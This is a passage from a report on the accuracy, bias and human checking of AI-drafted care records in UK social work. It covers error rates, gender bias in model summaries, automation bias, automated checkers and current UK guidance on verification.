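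Published error rates vary too much for any single figure to be safe to quote. *MEDAI-LLM-SUMM*, a checklist for reporting studies of medical summaries, gives hallucination rates from 1.47% to 61.6%. Some of that range must come from differences in the models and documents, but researchers also count errors differently. One team may report the share of sentences that contain an error, and another the share of summaries that do. In the GPT-4 study, hallucinations in 1.47% of sentences would mean hallucinations in 42% of notes if each affected note had only one such sentence.

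The checklist also cites a review of 30 studies of medical summaries. Only two tested the system on data from an institution or population not involved in its development, and only one analysed the risk to patients. If a vendor's brochure gives a low error rate, a council should therefore ask what the vendor counted and whose conversations it used.

### Accents and speech differences

An average error rate can also hide large differences between speakers. According to CASCAIDr, the Ada Lovelace Institute's study found incorrect transcription especially where people had accents or spoke in dialect. The evidence comes from interviews, so it doesn't show how much worse the tools performed for those speakers.

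The Auditor General of Ontario names accents as a way bias could enter medical notes. The Ontario tests could have helped to show whether this happens, but they did not. Supply Ontario asked vendors to describe how they controlled bias but did not require test results. Bias controls made up 2% of the total score.

Error rates are likely to differ between speakers, because a speech recogniser's estimates of which words are probable depend on the speech in its training data. The software will more often choose the wrong words when someone's pronunciation is unusual in that data. This could affect people with regional or foreign accents, people whose speech has changed after a stroke, people with learning disabilities and young children. Social workers meet many people in these groups, so a tool that does well on office meetings may do much worse on home visits.

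A summary can make transcription errors harder to notice, because a language model may turn a badly garbled transcript into fluent prose and leave out the parts that made no sense. Bruff told the CELCIS webinar that transcription had become much more accurate in recent years, "depending on how you measure accuracy". For a social worker, the useful measure would be how accurately the tool transcribes the person they are about to visit.

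### Bias that no single record reveals

Suppose a council's drafts tend to describe men as "unable" to wash and women as "requiring assistance" with washing. Either phrase could be accurate, so a worker who checked every draft against the audio might approve them all. The council's files would still make men's needs look greater than women's.

In *Evaluating gender bias in large language models in long-term care*, Rickman (2025) tested for this kind of bias using social workers' descriptions of 617 older people's needs, which a London council had recorded between 2010 and 2020. Rickman made a second version of each description with only the gender changed, so that "Mrs Smith is an 87 year old, white British woman" became "Mr Smith is an 87 year old, white British man". Four language models then summarised both versions at six lengths, producing 29,616 summaries. Because the two versions differed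 only in gender, a consistent difference between the men's and women's summaries must have come from the model.

Google's Gemma showed the largest differences. Its summaries used "unable" 373 times for men and 276 times for women, and "complex" 167 times for men and 105 times for women. "Disabled" appeared 18 times for men and once for women. Physical health terms were about 5% more common in the men's summaries, and mental health terms were about 8% more common.

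In one pair of summaries, Gemma's summary described a man of 84 who lived alone as having "a complex medical history, no care package and poor mobility". Its summary of the same description with a woman's name described her as independent and able to maintain her personal care "despite her limitations". In another pair, the man's summary listed hospital treatment for delirium, a chest infection and Covid-19, while the woman's referred to "subsequent health complications".

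Few of these differences came from invented illnesses. Rickman searched the summaries for 54 medical terms that were absent from the original descriptions, and found only 18 cases across all four models. Gemma mostly left out or softened women's conditions. A social worker who checked a woman's summary for false statements would therefore have found little to correct.

The worker would not have noticed a pattern either. Gemma used the word "complex" about 45 times per 1,000 summaries of men and 28 times per 1,000 summaries of women. Someone who approves ten drafts a week would have to count uses of the word for years to see that difference.

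Meta's Llama 3 showed no significant differences between men and women on any of Rickman's measures, so the bias is not an unavoidable feature of AI summaries. A council therefore can't tell whether its own tool is biased without testing the tool and knowing which model it uses.

LSE's announcement of the study, *AI tools risk downplaying women's health needs in social care* (2025), links the result to the use of language models by over half of England's local authorities. But Rickman did not examine which models those authorities use. Newcastle's version of Magic Notes relies on a model from OpenAI, which the study did not test. The study's versions of Gemma and Llama 3 were small models from 2024, chosen partly because they could run on the secure computer that held the records.

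The test also had a narrow scope. The descriptions were 200 to 500 words long, much shorter than a full care record or the transcript of an hour's visit. Rickman excluded records that mentioned domestic violence or sex-specific body parts, because changing the gender would have changed the situation. This removed some of the cases where bias might matter most. The study covered only gender, so it can't show whether summaries also differ by ethnicity, class or disability.

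The study did not follow any care decisions, so it does not show whether biased summaries lead to less care. Rickman argues that a manager who reads about a man's "complex medical history" may give his case priority over that of a woman with the same needs. Meeting the woman in person should correct some of that impression, but Rickman thinks it optimistic to expect it to correct all of it.

### How accurate are records that people write?

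Records written without AI also contain errors and omissions. In a study of home care, about half of the problems discussed during visits were missing from the record. Some of those omissions may have been reasonable, since a record is not meant to contain everything. But an AI draft that misses a few problems could still be better than a worker's record that leaves out half of them.

Several accounts from practice support that possibility. Some of the Ada Lovelace Institute's interviewees said that AI captured information "they might otherwise forget". Morgan told the CELCIS webinar that case records in Dumfries and Galloway had become more detailed and accurate with Magic Notes, but gave no measurements. In *Making Visible, Making Invisible*, by Joung, Nam and colleagues, four South Korean social workers used an AI scribe for two weeks in older people's home care. The workers said it brought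 up information they had missed during interviews. They also found and corrected errors while re-entering the text into their existing system.

A 2022 study by Moramarco and colleagues, cited by Asgari and colleagues, found an average of one error and four omissions per human-written medical note. The table compares these notes with notes from BART, an older language model in the same study, and from GPT-4. The GPT-4 figures are calculated from the results of Asgari and colleagues.

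| Who or what wrote the note | Errors or hallucinations per note | Omissions per note |
|---|---|---|
| People | 1 | 4 |
| BART | 3.9 | 6.6 |
| GPT-4, average of all experiments | 0.4 | 3.8 |
| GPT-4, one of the two best experiments | 0.1 | 2.2 |

On these numbers, GPT-4 did better than people, and the best prompts did much better. However, the two teams may not have counted the same things, since Moramarco and colleagues counted errors and Asgari and colleagues counted hallucinations. The last row also overstates the software's performance, because it comes from one of the best results among 18 experiments. A prompt the team refined on a small set of mock consultations might do worse on new ones.

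Asgari and colleagues also made a more direct comparison by having members of their clinical team write notes from the transcripts. The clinicians' notes had slightly more hallucinations than the AI's but fewer omissions. This result is less favourable to the software than it first appears, because omissions made up most of the major errors in the GPT-4 notes. It was also an unusual test of human note-taking, since clinicians normally write from memory and their own notes after talking to a patient, not from a complete transcript.

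Other comparisons have produced conflicting results. In one that *MEDAI-LLM-SUMM* cites, AI summaries of radiology reports and clinical records were as good as those of medical experts in 45% of cases and better in 36%. But in *Developing and Evaluating Large Language Model–Generated Emergency Medicine Handoff Notes* (2024), doctors' own notes scored higher on every quality measured. On a scale from 1 to 5, they averaged 4.90 for correctness, against 4.52 for the AI's notes, and 4.16 for completeness, against 4.00. These studies tested older models on medical documents, so they don't show whether AI or people write better records in social care.

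These comparisons also leave out what a worker sees but a microphone does not pick up. A study that used the transcript as the standard of truth would not count the omission of such details from an AI draft as an error. Joung and colleagues found that workers began comparing their own observations with the recording, and could come to give it more weight than what they had seen. A record could then reflect the conversation more accurately but lose some of what the worker noticed.

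### What would make the comparison fair

A fair study would record many real visits and randomly assign workers either to receive an AI draft or to write the record themselves. Assessors who did not know how each record had been written would then compare every record with the audio. They would also need a separate account of the visit, perhaps from a second practitioner, so that they could consider unspoken evidence.

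The assessors would have to use the same definitions for both groups and give serious errors more weight than trivial ones. Otherwise a record with one false statement about suicide would score better than one with three misspelled street names. The study should include enough people with strong accents or speech difficulties to report their results separately. The assessors should also look for differences across the whole set of records, as Rickman did, because scoring each record separately would not reveal them.

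A fair comparison of AI-assisted and handwritten records would have to test the version of the tool that councils use now, with their own templates. The AI-assisted records would have to be ones that workers had approved after their usual checks, because it would be unfair to compare a raw draft with a finished handwritten record. The researchers would also have to measure how long each record took. If the software produces a draft in a few minutes and a worker spends an hour correcting it, the result should be compared with a handwritten record that took an hour and a few minutes to write.

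## How well do people catch errors in AI drafts?

Doctors missed two-thirds of the faulty AI drafts they reviewed in what is probably the closest published test to checking a care record. No such experiment appears to exist in social work, so nearly all the evidence on catching errors comes from medicine. Beth Weaver, a professor of criminal and social justice, told a webinar transcribed in CELCIS's *Is AI your new critical friend in social work practice?* (2026) that the evidence of people overriding or resisting AI outputs "is thin". The social workers who told the Ada Lovelace Institute that they would catch AI errors may be right, but nobody has tested whether they do.

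### Why reading a draft is different from writing one

A worker who writes up the visit to the 82-year-old man from scratch has to remember how he gets upstairs, and will notice if they can't. A worker who reads "independent on the stairs" in a draft only has to decide whether it sounds right, and it would sound right for many men of 82.

Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough scrutiny. The review *Augmentation or erosion?* reports that researchers first described it in aviation and later found it among clinicians using decision software. Parasuraman and Manzey's 2010 review of studies in aviation, medicine and the military explained it as a problem of attention. According to the summary of their findings in *When Helpfulness Overrides Causal Caution* (2026), people are especially likely to skip their own checks when they have a lot on their minds. Most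 social workers are in that position at the end of a day of visits. Fluent writing may make the bias worse by sounding more certain than it should, but *Augmentation or erosion?* found no study that tested this directly.

Attention also fades when errors are rare. If 5% of drafts contain a consequential error, a worker who approves ten drafts a week will see one about every two weeks. In between, careful reading turns up nothing important, so the worker has less and less reason to keep doing it.

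*Augmentation or erosion?* describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms with suggestions from what they believed was a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were all correct, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. The least experienced radiologists rated 79.7% of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was correct, but only 19.8% when it was wrong. The most experienced fell from 82.3% to 45.5%. Every radiologist saw the ten correct suggestions first, so it is unclear how much that run contributed to the errors. The radiologists could check each suggestion against the mammogram, whereas a social worker without the audio has much less to check a draft against.

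A related problem is anchoring, where people stay too close to the first version they see. In the pathology experiment *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), experts made their own estimates from tissue samples and then saw an AI's. In 67 of 560 assessments, they changed their estimate to the AI's side of a 25% threshold. These changes were right 29 times and wrong 38 times. Time pressure did not make the wrong changes more frequent (they stayed at about 7% of assessments), but it seemed to make them more severe. The experts had settled on an answer before they saw the AI's, which a social worker who opens a draft straight after a visit usually hasn't done.

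Readers may not suspect an omission, because nothing in the text looks wrong. *For the record*, a review of voice tools in dentistry and wider healthcare, makes this point about clinical notes. *Clinical AI Scribes in primary care* reports that the content scribes most often left out included psychosocial context, such as stressors, concerns and social history. Omissions probably matter more in social care, because this context may be the reason for an assessment visit, while a GP's note is often adequate without it.

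The worker can only notice that the draft leaves out bathing if they remember the man saying he had stopped having baths. Workers forget details like that first as the days pass, and after several similar visits they may also attribute a remark to the wrong family.

Delay also makes anchoring worse, because a worker who remembers little will rely more on the draft to fill the gaps. Writing down five or six key facts before opening the draft would take a minute and give the worker something independent to compare it with.

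### Doctors and planted errors

Biro and colleagues (2025) gave 20 primary care doctors 18 patient messages, each with a reply drafted by AI. Four of the replies contained errors. The doctors could edit each reply before "sending" it, and the researchers checked whether the edits removed the errors. PcMED Project's *Do Physicians Correctly Identify Errors in AI Generated Responses*, a summary for clinicians, reports that the doctors missed 66.6% of the faulty drafts on average. Each faulty draft was missed by at least 13 of the 20 doctors, and only one doctor addressed all four.

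Afterwards, 90% of the doctors agreed that the drafts were trustworthy and 75% that they were safe to use. So a council that asks its staff whether they trust a tool will learn very little about how many errors they are missing.

The study included only four faulty drafts, and doctors may take less care when no real patient will read the reply. The doctors also had no conversation to remember, whereas a social worker was at the visit and might notice that a draft describes something that never happened. On the other hand, more than a fifth of the drafts were faulty, and reviewers who see errors that often should find it easier to stay alert than reviewers who see one every two weeks.

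In *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* (Fox, Markham and colleagues, 2026), the doctors reviewing draft replies to patients' messages caught roughly a quarter to a third of omissions, and a similar share of factual errors. This counts against the idea that people are uniquely bad at spotting omissions, but the doctors still missed most errors of both kinds. A missing warning in a short reply should also be easier to notice than a missing remark in the record of an hour's conversation.

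People trained to evaluate AI output can still miss its errors. In the randomised trial *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, 44 doctors in Pakistan diagnosed six written cases in 75 minutes. All had completed 20 hours of training on AI, including how to evaluate its output critically. Half could consult accurate recommendations from ChatGPT. For the other half, the researchers deliberately put errors in the recommendations for three of the six cases.

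Doctors given accurate recommendations scored 84.9% on diagnostic reasoning, and those given flawed ones scored 73.3%, a difference of 14 percentage points after adjustment. Only three of the six flawed-group cases contained errors, so if scores on the other three were unaffected, the loss on the cases with errors was about 28 points. Doctors did not have to use the recommendations, and NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong* reports that about 70% did. The trial had no untrained group for comparison, so the training may have helped somewhat. Diagnosing a patient also differs from proofreading a note, though a worker checking a draft that ends with a recommendation for home care has to do some of both.

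### What reviewers change

Studies of real edits show that clinicians do revise AI drafts. *What do clinicians edit in ambient AI-drafted clinical documentation?* found that they often corrected names, doses and details of tests. They also turned paragraphs into lists, moved material between sections and cut repetition. The amount of editing varied widely between clinicians. *Consumer-to-Clinical Language Shifts in Ambient AI Draft Notes and Clinician-Finalized Documentation* (2026), which tracked everyday and medical terms, classed 28 clinicians (13.5%) as heavy editors and found that another four made almost no changes to those terms.

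Editing AI drafts may not improve the care that follows. *Towards physician-centered oversight of conversational diagnostic AI* (2025) tested a system that interviewed actors playing patients and drafted notes for a doctor to edit and authorise. The doctors edited the notes often, mostly to shorten and tidy them. An independent panel compared edited and unedited notes and found no statistically significant improvement in measures such as the appropriateness of the diagnoses and management plans. The unedited notes may have been good already, but the result would also fit a tendency among reviewers to improve the wording and leave the substance alone.

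Reviewers can also introduce errors into a correct draft. *Generating Real‐World Evidence From AI Deployed in Health Systems* cites a study in which AI and people separately extracted quality measures from hospital records. When they disagreed, the human was wrong nearly half the time. A worker who changes a date from memory may be replacing a correct date with a wrong one.

### When professionals edited the text first

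Hospitals dealt with a similar problem before AI scribes, when speech recognition software typed up doctors' dictated notes. *Analysis of Errors in Dictated Clinical Documents Assisted by Speech Recognition Software* (Zhou, Blackley and colleagues, 2018) examined 217 of these notes from two US health organisations. A professional transcriptionist edited each note, and then the doctor reviewed and signed it. The researchers carefully transcribed the audio themselves and counted the errors left at each stage.

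The software's versions contained 468 clinically significant errors, meaning errors that could plausibly affect a patient's care, directly or indirectly. The transcriptionists reduced the number by 91%, to 41, and the doctors then roughly halved it, to 21.

This comparison is a little unfair to the doctors, because the errors that the transcriptionists missed were probably the hardest to see. But the transcriptionists also had better working conditions. They edited text for a living, would normally have the recording to listen to, and worked on drafts with an average of 38 errors each, which were obviously unfinished. The doctors received text that looked clean, but about one note in seven had a significant error. They took more than 23 hours to sign half the notes, and 146 days to sign one. A social worker checking an AI draft is in the doctors' position, except that no transcriptionist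 has corrected the draft first.

One error was missed in both reviews. The doctor had dictated oxycodone every four hours *as needed* for pain, and the software dropped "as needed". The resulting sentence was grammatical and medically plausible, but it meant giving an opioid around the clock.

Even people assigned only to find errors miss some. Two trained annotators separately checked a sample of 33 notes, and each missed about 22% of the errors the other found. Most of the errors that only one of them found were minor.

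### What happens to 1,000 drafts

Suppose a council's workers approve 1,000 drafts, 5% of which contain one consequential error each, and the workers catch 60% of those errors. They will correct 30 of the 50, and 20 will enter the care record. In general, the number that gets through is

drafts × share with an error × (1 − share caught).

Both percentages are illustrative. The 60% is higher than the roughly one third of errors that doctors caught in Biro and colleagues' study. The 5% could be too high or too low. In *Quality of Clinical Notes Created by Ambient Listening Generative AI*, doctors rated 356 of their own AI drafts and reported potentially serious errors of each main type in about 2%. But the GPT-4 notes on mock consultations averaged almost one major error each. *One note in three* (Fox, Markham and colleagues, 2026), an audit of three commercial scribes, found at least one verified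 failure in 31.3% of 565 notes, although many of those failures would not change anybody's care.

Suppose the vendor releases a better model and only 3% of drafts contain a consequential error. If the workers read as carefully as before, 12 errors will get through instead of 20. But they will see errors less often and may start to read faster.

| Situation | Drafts with an error | Share caught | Errors corrected | Errors entering the record |
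|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting case | 50 | 60% | 30 | 20 |
| Same tool, reviewers like Biro and colleagues' doctors | 50 | 33% | 17 | 33 |
| Better tool, same attention | 30 | 60% | 18 | 12 |
| Better tool, less attention | 30 | 33% | 10 | 20 |
| Better tool, even less attention | 30 | 20% | 6 | 24 |

In the fourth row, the tool makes 40% fewer errors, but the record is no better than at the start. Nobody has measured how quickly attention falls as drafts improve, so it's unclear whether this would happen. Attention would matter less if the tool became good enough. At an error rate of 2%, workers who approved every draft unread would let through only 20 errors.

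The council would not notice the problem in the fourth row. Its workers would correct 10 errors per 1,000 drafts instead of 30, so the tool would seem three times as reliable to them and to any manager who counted corrections. Just as many errors would still enter the record as before.

### Does checking replace the thinking that writing does?

Andrew Reece of the British Association of Social Workers objects that writing is part of understanding a case, a concern that would remain even if people caught every error. Paul Michael Garrett, a social work academic in Galway whom Weaver cited at the CELCIS webinar, goes further, arguing that analysing interactions and writing case notes are integral to reflective practice. He thinks delegating them to AI could weaken or even eliminate that reflection.

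The invented visit shows how this could happen. The man has stopped having baths, his hip hurts, he has had a fall, and his daughter can't cope with the nights. A worker writing a paragraph about this has to decide whether these are four problems or one. Perhaps he avoids baths because he is afraid of falling, and perhaps his daughter is up at night because he is also afraid of falling on the way to the toilet. The AI draft puts the baths under "personal care", the hip under "health" and the daughter under "carer's needs". A worker checking it can confirm that every sentence is true without asking how the problems are connected.

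Supporters of the tools reply that practitioners now pay more attention to the person during the visit. The Somerset practitioner, for example, felt fully focused on the client. In *Transforming Cardiology with AI*, a clinic reports that doctors looked at their patients more and listened better as soon as they stopped typing. Parker thinks the tools could let social workers spend much more time with the people in their care. In Weaver's research, some practitioners using ChatGPT said its speed could free them for more analytical work.

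These benefits are plausible, and a worker who watches the man's face instead of a notepad may well notice more. But noticing more also leaves the worker with more to interpret after the visit, and some workers did that thinking while they wrote their notes. If the time saved goes to another visit, they lose that time to think.

The evidence on both sides is weak. The evidence for better attention comes only from what practitioners say, and Weaver gave a good reason to be careful with it: police officers thought AI helped them write reports faster, but research found that it did not. The police reports became more accurate and consistent, though they lost some of the nuance in officers' own accounts. Nobody seems to have measured whether social workers understand a case less well when they check a draft than when they write one. Weaver called the effect of these tools on practitioners' critical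 thinking "really understudied".

Reece's argument is strongest for the analysis, where the worker explains what the facts mean and what should happen next. It is weaker for details such as an address, a list of medicines or who attended a meeting, because workers gain little insight from typing these out. Workers who record the visit but write their own report, as some of the Ada Lovelace Institute's interviewees did, still do the analysis themselves and have the benefit of a transcript.

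New staff are probably most at risk of relying too heavily on AI drafts. An experienced worker may form a view in the car after a visit and use the record only to write it down. A newer worker is still learning to form a view, and one of Weaver's interviewees thought such a worker might use AI as "a bit more of a crutch".

### Links from the draft to its source

Some software can link each sentence of a draft to the passage it came from, so that a worker can click on "drinks occasionally" and see what the client said about alcohol. This should make hallucinations much quicker to find. It doesn't help with omissions, because there is no sentence to click on. It also can't reveal a misheard word unless the link plays the audio. If the software heard "can't" as "can", a worker who clicked on "independent on the stairs" would find "I can manage the stairs" in the transcript and wrongly take the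 draft to be correct.

That reassurance could be dangerous. Chanda, Wies and colleagues (2026) report the closest test in *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*. They gave 46 doctors questions about skin conditions. The doctors answered each question alone, then saw an AI's answer with links to guidelines, textbooks and case reports. They rated whether each source supported the AI's answer, and could change their own answer.

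Overall, the doctors improved from 70.8% correct to 82.6%, but they sometimes abandoned a correct answer when the AI was wrong. They kept it in 23 of 25 cases when they thought none of the sources supported the AI, and in only 8 of 23 when they thought at least one did.

Those numbers are small, and the researchers did not assign the supportive links at random, so the questions with convincing links may have been harder in other ways. Textbooks also differ from a transcript of a conversation the reader took part in. Still, Chanda and colleagues show that people can read the source and become more convinced of something false. A link helps a worker who is prepared to find that the passage doesn't support the sentence. The doctors judged that about 40% of the individual sources did not support the answers they were attached to.

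### Automated flags and a second AI

A second AI can also compare the draft with the transcript and flag problems for the worker. This works fairly well for statements that are in the draft. In a 2026 study by Chung and colleagues, cited in *One note in three*, an AI checker with access to the patient's record agreed with clinicians on 93.2% of the statements in hospital summaries. At that rate, the checker and a clinician would disagree on about two statements in a note of 29.

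AI checkers are much worse at catching omissions than added or altered facts. *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* tested eight versions of an AI checker on pairs of medical notes, each consisting of an accurate note and a copy with a fact removed, added or altered. A checker got a pair right if it scored the flawed copy lower. The checkers got 79% to 94% of pairs right when a fact was added or altered, but 50% to 63% when one was missing, where guessing would get 50%. This is probably because an omission leaves the software no particular text to check.

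A worker has only one draft and no perfect copy to compare it with, so figures for single notes are more useful. One checker, which used a Google Gemini model, flagged 90.9% of the notes with added or altered facts and 19.9% of those with a missing fact. It wrongly flagged 2.1% of the accurate notes. Some other versions were useless because they flagged almost a third of the accurate notes. A worker with ten accurate drafts a week would get about three false alarms and would soon start to ignore them.

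The most successful remedy was to have the software first list the facts in the transcript and then look for each one in the note. One version caught 36.9% of the notes with omissions and wrongly flagged 6.2% of accurate notes. Another caught 24.6% and wrongly flagged 2.7%, and it could also identify the missing fact for the reviewer. Neither could reliably detect that a fact was missing from its proper place if the note mentioned it in passing elsewhere.

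Fox and colleagues work at Composo, a company that runs AI checkers of this kind, so they have a commercial interest in them. But they published their test data and prompts, and most of their results reflect poorly on the technology. The consultations in their tests were acted, simulated or written for the purpose. When they tried the checkers on notes from real products, the settings that had worked in the tests did not carry over.

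Scribe vendors' own figures need more caution. One vendor, whose results Fox and colleagues describe in their audit, reported that an automated reviewer flagged errors in 24.4% of its notes, while clinicians working without one flagged errors in 6.2%. The software may have found errors that the clinicians missed, or flagged things that did not matter. Another vendor cut its flagged rate to about a quarter just by counting reasonable inferences as supported. The audit's own results also depended heavily on such choices. Given the same suspected errors, the same AI model confirmed 9.3% of them under a strict instruction and 79.0% under a lenient one.

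An automated check that relies on the transcript will not find a misheard word. For other errors, the 1,000 drafts allow a rough estimate of how much a second AI could help. Suppose that three-quarters of the 50 consequential errors are omissions, as in the GPT-4 study. A checker with the Gemini results above would flag about 11 of the 12 additions and alterations and 8 of the 38 omissions. It would also flag 20 drafts with no errors. If the workers corrected all 19 flagged errors and still caught 60% of the other 31, 12 errors would enter the record instead of 20.

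But workers may read an unflagged draft less carefully because they assume the software has already checked it. If they caught only a third of the remaining errors, as doctors did in Biro and colleagues' study, 21 would get through, one more than with no checker.

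## What do the rules now require, and why do they stop short of a standard?

UK rules on AI in care require a person to check what the software writes and answer for the result. A verification standard would also specify which reference to use, how thorough to be and what proof to keep. Most current rules leave those decisions to the worker or the employer.

### The rules for social care in England

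Social Work England's professional standards make every social worker on its register accountable for the quality of their practice. They also require clear, accurate and up-to-date records that document how social workers reach their decisions. The duty is the same whether a worker types the record or approves a draft. If the 82-year-old man's record wrongly describes him as independent on the stairs, the worker who approved it is accountable, even if the error came from the software.

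A requirement to document decisions goes further than a requirement for accuracy. If the worker merely agreed with the draft's recommendation of home care, the record can't show how they reached the decision, even if every fact in it is right.

However, the standards cover what makes a good record but not how to check one. If a draft happens to be correct, a worker who skims it will file the same record as one who spends an hour checking it against the transcript, and a manager reading the record later can't tell how carefully it was checked.

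On its page of 29 September 2026, the Department of Health and Social Care tells adult social care providers, such as care homes, that a member of care staff "must review" each care plan written with AI for accuracy. The reviewer can be any member of care staff, including one who has never met the person. Such a reviewer could compare the plan with older paperwork but would not remember a request that the plan leaves out. The department also warns that there is limited evidence that generative AI can write truly personalised care plans, yet it requires a review only for accuracy, so a plan could pass even if it would suit another resident equally well.

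The guidance of 20 November 2026, from the same department and the Department for Education, is non-statutory. Councils must follow statutory guidance unless they have a good reason not to, but that duty does not apply here. The Department for Education aims the guidance mainly at councils, though its principles also apply to other organisations that provide social care. It comes with a quick guide for practitioners.

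The Department of Health and Social Care called the guidance "a single national reference point" when announcing it, and listed principles on governance, accountability, data protection and professional oversight, alongside practical advice. The announcement does not mention what a draft should be checked against, how thoroughly, or how to prove that it was checked. Councils should look for these first in the practical advice. The department expects the guidance to reduce variation between councils, but a principle of oversight is unlikely to reduce variation in checking, because the social workers who spent two minutes on a draft and those who spent an hour already accepted responsibility for it.

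The announcement gives employers more responsibility than many earlier texts do. Isabelle Trowler, the chief social worker at the Department for Education, said organisations "must take responsibility for governing, implementing and supporting" the use of AI. This matters for checking because the employer decides how many visits a worker makes in a week.

Councils also have their own procedures, some of which share wording. Bromley Council's *Artificial Intelligence (AI)* (2026), Sutton Council's *Artificial Intelligence (AI) in Adult Social Care* (2026) and Islington Council's *Artificial Intelligence (AI) in Adult Social Care* (2026) all open with the same paragraph. That paragraph also appears in a Procedures Online template, *Artificial Intelligence (AI) in Adult Social Care*. The template advises workers to use AI tools "carefully". The three London boroughs added their chapters within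 six weeks of one another in April and May 2026. A precise instruction about checking could reach many councils quickly if it were added to the template.

Other councils have written rules for particular tools. Newcastle, for example, requires a "thorough review" of Magic Notes drafts, which sounds stricter than "carefully" but is no more specific.

### What NHS England adds

NHS England's *Using AI-enabled ambient scribing products in health and care settings*, published in March 2026, contains the most detailed instructions on checking. It covers information governance (the rules for handling personal data) and addresses care organisations as well as hospitals and GP practices. The Information Commissioner's Office, the UK's data protection regulator, was among the bodies that reviewed it.

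NHS England makes the user of a scribe "responsible and accountable" for the accuracy of what goes into the record. The user must check the notes every time and correct any inaccuracies before adding them. Some outputs need a further check. For example, if the scribe has translated a conversation, someone who understands the language may have to confirm the translation.

On thoroughness, NHS England asks for a check "within a timeframe that allows for a meaningful review". This could mean that clinicians need enough time to read the draft properly, or that they should read it soon, before they forget the conversation. Both rules would be sensible, but a clinician who waited a week after the appointment and then spent ten minutes reading the draft could follow the first rule but break the second.

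The rules don't specify what clinicians should check a record against, but they affect what is available for the check. NHS England suggests wording for professionals to use with patients that includes a promise to delete the recording after checking the notes. The audio should therefore still exist during the check, and a clinician who doubts a word can replay it.

Once a professional has signed off a summary as "accurate and adequate for its purposes", the organisation can delete both the recording and the transcript. Deletion protects the patient's privacy, since a recording contains much that does not belong in a health record. But it also removes the evidence needed to find out whether the professional checked the summary properly. An exception lets organisations keep the originals if they need them to monitor the tool's safety and accuracy. A hospital could probably use it to keep a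 sample of recordings and compare them with the notes its staff approved.

The word "adequate" is useful because it covers important omissions, and most of the major errors in the GPT-4 study were omissions. A rule that mentions only accuracy may lead workers to look only for false statements.

As proof of review, NHS England recommends adding a line to the end of a letter or summary. Its example states that a scribe helped to write the letter and that a professional has reviewed it and "takes responsibility for the content". This helps later readers, who would otherwise not know that the text began as an AI draft. But the line doesn't show whether the clinician glanced at the letter or replayed the whole consultation.

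NHS England's *Guidance on the use of AI-enabled ambient scribing products*, a separate document for technology leaders, covers choosing and running the software. Its second version told organisations to make sure that users "review and approve" outputs, to audit clinical documentation regularly and to collect monitoring data independently of the manufacturer. Such audits could find errors that individual clinicians had missed. The same version said that clinicians must be able to find and correct errors "without significantly slowing their workflow". Better software can make corrections quicker, but reading a transcript of several thousand words will still slow clinicians down.

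NHS England replaced that version on 29 July 2026. The same day, it and the medicines and devices regulator, the MHRA, wrote to NHS leaders about which scribes count as medical devices. The second version had said that a scribe that summarises conversations would probably count. The letter, NHS England's *Medical device regulation for ambient voice technology products* (2026), says that some products that only transcribe, summarise, draft letters or suggest clinical codes for a clinician to review are not medical devices.

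The exemption makes the clinician's review more important, because it assumes that a clinician will look at the output and frees qualifying products from the requirements for medical devices. However, the letter describes the review only as "reviewing, validating and approving" what the tool generates. NHS England and the MHRA also ask hospital boards to consider automation bias and monitor the risks, which is more than most of the social care texts do.

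The letter and the March guidance also differ on timing. In March, NHS England required clinicians to correct inaccuracies before the information entered the record, while the letter requires review before anyone relies on the information for patient care. A hospital that followed only the letter might leave an unchecked note in the record until the patient's next appointment, when a different doctor could open it and assume somebody had read it.

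### Scotland and Wales

Social Care Wales, which regulates the country's care workforce, published its *AI guide for social care in Wales* in 2025, more than a year before England's national guidance. It tells workers that their experience and judgement should "always take precedence and make the final decisions". This settles what to do when a worker disagrees with a draft, but is less helpful when the worker hasn't noticed anything wrong.

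The Scottish Social Services Council (SSSC) adapted the Welsh text for its own workforce. Its *Five key principles for the responsible use of AI* (2026) tells workers to "always check AI generated information" and to report any inaccuracies to their manager straight away. If workers reported every misheard name, managers would soon have a useful count of the errors that staff find, but they would probably ask workers to stop reporting every one.

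One principle comes close to saying what a record should be checked against. Under the heading of bias, SSSC tells workers never to use AI as their "only source of information" when supporting people. Taken literally, this would stop a worker from checking an AI summary only against the AI transcript. They would also have to check it against the audio, handwritten notes or memory. SSSC may not have had transcripts in mind, but this reading would deal with the error on the stairs.

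McLaughlin, Dickie and Wallace (2026) issued *Interim Guidance on the use of Artificial Intelligence (AI)* to NHS boards and councils on 17 August 2026, on behalf of the Scottish Government, the councils' association COSLA and the Digital Office for Scottish Local Government. They ask for "appropriate human oversight" of decisions that affect people and encourage every organisation to have a group of staff from different professions overseeing AI.

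For scribes, they refer readers to NHS England's guidance, but note that the Scottish context differs in some respects. A social worker in Scotland may therefore find the most detailed advice on checking in a document from the English health service. The two sets of advice differ on consent. SSSC tells workers to get people's consent when using AI in their care, while NHS England says that professionals don't need explicit consent if they tell people about the scribe and let them object.

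### Five questions for each text

The table compares these texts on the five parts of a verification standard. A dash means the text does not address that part. The row for the November 2026 guidance covers only what the departments announced about it, and its practical advice may go further.

| Text | Who checks? | What do they check? | Against which reference? | How thoroughly? | With what proof? |
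|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Social Work England's professional standards | The social worker | The record must be accurate and document how the worker reached decisions | – | – | – |
| Department of Health and Social Care, September 2026 | A member of care staff | Care plans, for accuracy | – | – | – |
| The two departments' guidance, November 2026, as announced | Principles on accountability and professional oversight | – | – | – | – |
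| Newcastle's rules for Magic Notes | The practitioner | The transcript and summary | – | "Thorough review" | – |
| NHS England, March 2026 | The user of the scribe | Every output, before it enters the record | None named, but translations may need a second person | "Meaningful review" | A suggested line saying that a professional reviewed the text |
| NHS England and the MHRA, July 2026 | The user of the scribe | Every output, before anyone relies on it for care | – | – | – |
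| SSSC, March 2026 | The worker | All AI-generated information | Something other than AI, on a literal reading | – | Reports of inaccuracies to a manager |

The texts are clearest about who checks a record because professions settled that question long before AI. Social workers have always been responsible for their own records. The question of what to check a draft against is newer. When a worker wrote up a visit from memory, there was no draft to check, so nobody needed a rule about what to check it against.

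Rules in other countries have similar gaps. Ahpra, Australia's regulator of health practitioners, holds practitioners who use an AI scribe responsible for checking that its records are accurate and relevant. The relevance requirement would apply to the remark about a cat that the social worker's colleague left in a child's file, but Ahpra's wording does not cover how to carry out the check.

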